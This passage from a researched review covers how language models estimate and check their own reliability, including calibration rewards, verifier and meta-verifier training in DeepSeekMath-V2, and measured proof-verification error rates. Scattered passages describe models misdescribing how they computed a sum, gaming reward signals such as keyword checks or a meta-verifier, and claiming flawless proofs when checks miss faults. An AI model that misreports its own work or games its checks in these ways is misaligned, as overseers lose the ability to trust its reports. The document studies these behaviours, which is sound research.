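On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions the error was still 0.21, which means the model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The clinic's learned rules had the same weakness with unfamiliar patients.

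The second model did almost as well on calibration, both on HotpotQA and elsewhere, so an outside judge can supply much of what a system doesn't know about its own reliability. But the self-rating model was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers on unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 against the second model's 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a single model can use the same internal information to solve a problem and to judge the solution.

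### ReFIne

In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward for longer mathematical reasoning and also tried to make the reasoning easier to check. A ReFIne model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use, writes a plan, works through the solution and gives an answer. It then assesses its solution and rates its confidence from 0 to 10.

Sun and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model in two stages. In the first, the models imitated about 8,000 worked examples in this format. The researchers had removed every example with a wrong answer, which left mostly high confidence scores, so they lowered some of the scores while preserving their ranking. Because all the remaining answers were correct, a low score didn't indicate a wrong answer, and the models had to learn that connection in the second stage.

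In the second stage the models attempted 2,000 problems, and 1,400 of these were ones that a Qwen3 model had already failed, to discourage overconfidence. The reward had four equal parts, for

- a right answer,
- all the sections in the right order,
- references in the working to the restatement, the facts and the plan, and
- confidence close to 1 for a right answer and close to 0 for a wrong one, using the squared error.

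The third part is crude because a program awards it if the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" appear in the working. Sun and colleagues report a separate analysis in which the references were genuine.

The "plain" models used for comparison were trained on the same amount of data, with a reward for right answers only. Even when asked for a confidence score, the largest plain model gave one on only 5.2% of its attempts at AIME, a hard math competition, while the ReFIne model almost always did. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the largest ReFIne model had a calibration error of 0.032, compared with 0.105 for the plain one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its calibration error was also lower, at 0.196 compared with 0.318, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.679 compared with 0.718. The two kinds of model had broadly similar accuracy.

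The biggest difference was on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where the plain model's error was 0.708 and the ReFIne model's was 0.043. Models of this size get most of these problems right, so the plain model's confidence scores were probably far too low. It had never been trained to give scores out of ten, so some of ReFIne's advantage may come from having learned how to use the scale.

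### Confidence in an answer and knowledge of the rule

A model can know how likely its answer is to be right without knowing how it got the answer. In a thought experiment, a surgeon puts a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He could keep a diary of these thoughts and find that they were always right, and still have no idea that the device existed.

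Anthropic's 2025 interpretability study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough total while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

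The difference matters for predicting mistakes. A child who uses the schoolbook method and forgets the carried 1 will get 85. The model would go wrong if its rough estimate were too far off. For example, an estimate of 101, combined with a last digit of 5, would suggest 105. Someone who believed the model's description of its method would look for the wrong kind of error, even if the model's confidence in its sums were perfectly calibrated.

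People may be no better at this. Johnson and colleagues mention a theory that the mind is "flat". On this theory, people explain their thinking by inferring from their conclusions how they might have reached them, often incorrectly, rather than by observing the thinking itself. If this is right, we could expect a model that learned from people's explanations to do the same.

The addition study also concerns a sum that the model did without writing anything down. When a model writes out its steps, they can influence the answer. Sun and colleagues corrupted the restatement, facts and plan in ReFIne's reasoning, and accuracy dropped sharply, so the model was using them.

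They also tested whether models report where an answer came from. They gave each problem twice, the second time adding that "an authoritative professor" had indicated the right answer. When the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one on the AIME problems, the largest ReFIne model mentioned it 96% of the time and the plain model 66%. This shows that training can make models report what they used more often, but a hint in the question is much easier to report than a calculation inside the model.

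### Can a model find its own mistakes?

A system that knew which of its steps were weak could go back and fix them. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking models to review and revise their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's score on a sample of primary-school word problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of revision. Some earlier experiments had looked more successful because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

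A good solver needs to be very selective about which answers it changes. If 95% of its answers are right, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Revising helps only if the chance of fixing a wrong answer is more than 19 times the chance of spoiling a right one. A model that spoils 2% of its right answers would have to fix 38% of its wrong ones to break even.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more favourable, though still mixed. When Sun and colleagues deliberately worsened the reasoning in correct ReFIne solutions, the model's confidence fell, so its score does respond to the quality of the argument. But *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) describes self-correction as still fragile and often dependent on carefully chosen prompts, separate checking programs or other outside support. Liu and colleagues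 cite research in which reasoning models stated false claims with high confidence, then reinforced their errors when they reflected on them.

Dahal and colleagues provide the clearest sign of progress. In their system, one copy of a model, the controller, assigns work to other copies and judges what they produce. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own olympiad proofs scored 0.55, which is nearly useless. The controller's verdicts on the same model's proofs scored 0.88, although it had no access to the right answers. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the controller spends extra computation on each verdict and can compare several attempts. Still, the result suggests that a model can judge proofs better than it does when rating one it has just written. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it almost disappeared in one test of GPT-5.5.

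The same system did worse on chess problems than a simpler one. Dahal and colleagues think, from a preliminary look at the records, that further checking sometimes led the system to abandon a correct answer, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

### Building the checking in

Several groups have proposed building self-monitoring into models instead of hoping that it will emerge from training. Two of the proposals are arguments for a research programme. In *LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call for a system with five parts: self-awareness, monitoring, evaluation, regulation and "meta-reflection". They use this framework to identify weaknesses in existing methods and suggest directions for research.

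Johnson and colleagues want "wise machines" that look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules of thumb, and notice when a strategy has produced a nonsensical result. They expect such machines to be more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. Like Yan and colleagues, they argue that the idea is worth trying, but they have not yet measured these benefits.

Ji and colleagues argue that monitoring counts as metacognition only if the system can use the result to evaluate or change what it does next. This is a useful test for all such designs. A model that prints "60% confident" under every shaky answer but never uses that estimate would fail it.

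In *Meta-R1*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a small language model monitors a larger one's reasoning. The small model first rates the problem's difficulty and chooses a strategy. While the larger model works, a program counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when the model changes direction. If there are too many, or if enough time has passed since the last check, the small model checks the latest passage for errors. When it finds one, the system inserts the small model's advice into the larger model's reasoning. A limit on the number of steps eventually forces an answer.

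Meta-R1 raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoner's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems from 84.0% to 85.7%, or to 87.0% with a slightly larger monitor. The version with the smaller monitor also used about a third less text. Removing the checks made during reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 95.9% to 94.5%. The abstract's claim of gains of up to 27.3% matches the relative gain over a rival method on the AIME problems, where the rival scored 55.0% and Meta-R1 scored 70.0%. The unmodified model scored 64.4% on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so Meta-R1's gain over that model amounts to fewer than two problems.

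The monitor has between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors. This fits Perlis's view that a monitor can be useful without much information about the system. But Dong and colleagues measured only accuracy and the amount of text, and did not test whether the combined system could give an estimate of how likely it was to be right.

Dahal and colleagues at Meta published their study, "agentic meta-reasoning", on 30 September 2026. It is mainly about control, the other sense of meta-reasoning, because the controller decides what to compute next. In each cycle the controller assesses what the workers have found, proposes several next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and assigns the chosen work. The comparison system used the same models and workers, but made each decision in a single step with access to the whole history.

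At the largest budgets, the new controller did better in all 12 comparisons, across three models and four sets of tasks. The average gain on each set was about four percentage points. The largest gain was on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, where Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 53.5% to 62.7%. On smaller budgets, the extra deliberation could lower scores. When rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the new controller and 62.7% without it at 400 calls to the model. At 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% with the controller and 65.3% without it. Dahal and colleagues caution that some differences may not be statistically significant. They also tested the design only as a whole, so the gain could have come from the staged decisions, the shorter notes or the better use of memory.

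Part of the controller's knowledge of reliability came from the researchers, who warned it in its written instructions that workers tend to rate themselves highly on solutions that contain a subtle error. They also told it to keep going unless it would stake the whole run on an answer. They wrote the warning by hand, much as MYCIN's experts wrote a number beside each rule. The warning doesn't include an error rate, and someone will have to revise it if a new model makes different mistakes.

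## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model trained to check the checker

Dahal and colleagues hand-wrote a warning to their controller that workers overrate their own solutions. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an attempt to train that caution into a model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes proofs in ordinary language, looks for faults in them, and judges whether the faults it reports are real.

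Shao and colleagues start from a weakness in the usual training, which rewards a model when its final answer is right. Bad reasoning can also produce a right answer. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Many proof problems also have no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often declare a proof valid even when it contains obvious logical flaws.

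### Right score, invented fault

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scored 0. They then trained a verifier to analyse a proof and finish with a score. Its first reward was

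R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward does not depend on which faults the verifier reports. Suppose line 8 of a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert scores the proof 0. A verifier that reports a fault in line 3, which is correct, and scores the proof 0 gets the full reward. Anyone who revises the proof based on that report will rewrite line 3 and leave the mistake in line 8.

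To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce these grades, and then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The complaint about line 3 now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

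With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may have learned partly to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are right.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence in *AdvancedMathBench* that the idea works. They trained one verifier with a reward for right verdicts only and another with a reward that also depended on the explanation, then tested both on 94 proofs that experts had judged. The first rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs and the second 72.1%, while both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. The sample is small, and their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it could compare each explanation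 with an expert's.

### The reward for admitting a flaw

When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore trained the proof writer, which they call the generator, to follow each proof with an honest assessment in the verifier's format. Its reward was

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z).

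R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score × R_meta, where R_score measures how close the generator's score for its own proof is to the verifier's, and R_meta is the meta-verification grade for its self-assessment.

If the verifier scores a proof 0 because of a fatal flaw, the generator receives a reward of 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24 for describing the flaw accurately and scoring the proof 0 itself. If it claims the proof is perfect, it receives 0. For a proof with a minor error, which the verifier scores 0.5, the generator receives 0.62 for an honest assessment and between 0.38 and 0.50 for claiming perfection, depending on the meta-verification grade. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the generator gets a much higher reward for repairing a flaw than for admitting it.

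These figures assume the verifier finds the flaw. If it misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that admits the flaw earns 0.76, and one that claims perfection can earn 1. The warning in the generator's instructions that "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!" is true only of faults the verifier can find.

The generator's score for itself also isn't a probability. Suppose its proof has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0. Leaving the meta-verification grade aside, the generator gets an average R_score of 0.7 by claiming 1 and only 0.5 by claiming 0.5. DeepSeek's reward therefore teaches it to name the likelier grade without indicating how much likelier that grade is. The squared-error reward that Damani and colleagues used would instead favour a stated confidence of 70%.

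### Labels from repeated checks

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier judges that analysis several times, and a majority vote decides whether the report is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is valid, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

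In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human labellers entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no rate of agreement.

The votes protect against false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which the system rejects a solution only if an independent check confirms one of the reported errors. It notes that models have already found errors in published papers that experts then confirmed, but that the models' reports have low precision, meaning many are wrong.

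Missed faults are harder to deal with, because DeepSeek's meta-verifier checks only the analyses that report a fault. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding a particular fault, eight analyses have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can't recognise that kind of fault, extra analyses won't help. The proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained on it as an example of a perfect proof.

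### Results and graders

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Its answer to the other Putnam problem had minor errors, so it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It did less well on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved 4 of the 6 problems and part of another.

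Other results in *DeepSeekMath-V2* come from DeepSeek's own verifier. On 91 in-house problems, the verifier rated the new model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with earlier versions of this verifier, and the competing models had no such training, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeek.

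Later systems have overtaken DeepSeekMath-V2 at the Olympiad. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that the best AI scores announced in 2025 were 35 out of 42. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models Celia and dots-note-3.0 had perfect scores on that year's problems. Xiaohongshu said the solutions went to the organisers for marking, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026).

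Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude graded those four. Their scores are therefore only as reliable as the agents are at finding faults in a proof.

### Five passes in a row

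A model that sometimes overlooks a fault might find it on a second reading. Huang and Yang (2025) relied on this in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their system needs no new training. A model writes a solution, tries to improve it, and then, under different instructions, lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step removes mistaken complaints, which is meta-verification by instruction alone. The model revises the solution and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks out of five.

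The system solved five of the six IMO problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When the same models wrote 32 solutions and chose the best themselves, they scored between 21% and 38%. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch any it missed. They did not measure its error rate.

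If one check misses a fault 10% of the time and the checks are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000. But if the verifier always catches the same 90% of faults and always misses the other 10%, it misses 10% of faults however many times the check is repeated.

Real verifiers probably fall between these extremes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. A wrong answer then passes k checks with probability α^k, and averaging this over all wrong answers gives the share that gets through. Answers that pass the early checks tend to have a high α, so each later check catches a smaller proportion of those that remain.

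If a verifier misses 10% of faults and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, Han's formula gives a probability of about 1 in 130 that five checks all miss a fault. A fault that has passed one check has a 37% chance of passing the second, and one that has passed four has a 67% chance of passing the fifth. Five checks are still much better than one, but treating them as independent gives a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, which is nearly 800 times too low.

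Faults that the verifier can never catch also limit how reliable the accepted answers can be. Suppose half of all candidate proofs are wrong and the verifier can never detect the faults in 10% of the wrong ones. Even if it accepts every correct proof and eventually rejects all the other wrong ones, only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, of the accepted proofs will be right. Han tested the theory on synthetic data, so the results show how correlation can matter, but not how large it is for any particular verifier.

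Repeated checks also reject good proofs. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof passes five checks 95% of the time but passes 64 only 53% of the time. A system that requires 64 passes therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, which DeepSeek's meta-verification was meant to provide.

### Measured error rates

Kong and colleagues measured how often models misjudge proofs, using 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics that experts had judged line by line. They published results for eleven models in 2026, including these five:

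| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when the explanation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but scored only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts'. So even a strong model in 2026 often gave the right verdict for a wrong or incomplete reason, as Shao and colleagues had feared. The error rates would probably be lower on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. They did not test DeepSeekMath-V2.

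The likelihood that an accepted proof is valid also depends on how many of the candidates are valid. If half are, the GPT-5.5 figures imply that about 75% of the proofs it accepts are valid. If only one in ten is valid, as might happen with very hard problems, that share falls to about 25%.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs, all with critical errors, of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It rejected 41, so it was right about 85% of the time, but all 7 proofs it accepted were wrong. Taking a majority vote over five judgments did not fix this, and neither did showing GPT-5 a correct solution.

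Kong and colleagues also tested repetition directly. Their own trained verifier accepted 23% of invalid proofs on the 94 held-out samples, and still accepted 15% when a proof had to pass all eight of eight checks. If every invalid proof had an independent 23% chance of passing each check, fewer than 1 in 100,000 would have passed all eight. Repetition removed about a third of the false acceptances, and most of the rest came from proofs that the verifier accepted repeatedly.

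Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, suggests why some faults survive checking. A standard check of whole proofs caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs but consistently missed the other two. Both made false claims in an area the model didn't know well and presented them as parts of a carefully structured argument, and rereading such a proof doesn't give the model the knowledge it lacks.

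Sun's alternative makes the model expand every step and support every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. With this method, the model rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of these, it did not assume a property that specialists take for granted. A test on only 21 proofs is weak evidence about error rates, but it suggests that changing how a model checks a proof can help where repeating the same check doesn't.

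Using several different models helps too, but less than one might expect. If n judges have errors with an average correlation ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models on a task that did not involve proofs, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

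Some results are more encouraging. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three votes by GPT-5.5 to judge each proof of a recent theorem in computer science, and accepted the proof if at least two votes were favourable. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. But if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 6% of the time.

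The results also depended on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same submissions, the number of problems counted as solved fell from 84 to 72 for one proof-writing system and from 96 to 84 for another, and rose by two or three for two others. Yang and colleagues therefore can't say exactly how many problems each system solved, but under both judges, one of the more elaborate systems had no clear advantage over a simpler one.

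### Who checks the meta-verifier?

Hume's regress would continue with a check on the meta-verifier, and then a check on that check. DeepSeek stopped the chain at the third level by having experts grade a set of the verifier's analyses and training the meta-verifier to match those grades.

Stopping there is reasonable because the work gets easier at each level. Finding a mistake in a long proof is hard, but once someone has pointed to line 8, deciding whether the number there could be zero may take only a minute. Shao and colleagues give this as a reason for automating the work, and add that models need fewer examples to learn it. A cloud-watcher who wonders how well she has estimated her own record doesn't have this advantage, because each of her questions is at least as hard to answer as the last.

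The advantage disappears when the verifier reports no fault, because there is no particular line to examine and confirming the verdict means checking the whole proof again. A formal proof checker could do this if someone translated the proof into its language, but DeepSeekMath-V2 works with ordinary prose.

Its three roles also depend heavily on one another. DeepSeek trained the generator from a copy of the verifier, and in the competition experiments a single model wrote the proofs and checked them. *QED* (2026), which describes another system for writing proofs, reports that when one model did both jobs in separate sessions, the verifier shared the prover's habits of reasoning and often missed subtle flaws in its proofs. Its developers therefore made the checking more independent.

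Expert labels can also be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in one large collection of proofs are 90.4% accurate, so a perfect verifier would disagree with nearly one in ten. One model already agreed with 87.7% of them, which leaves little room to recognise a better verifier by its agreement with the labels. A verifier can also match many labels using superficial features. On the same collection, Mahdavi and colleagues matched 65% of the labels with a rule that rejected any proof of a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted any other proof that used a row of three dashes to separate its sections.
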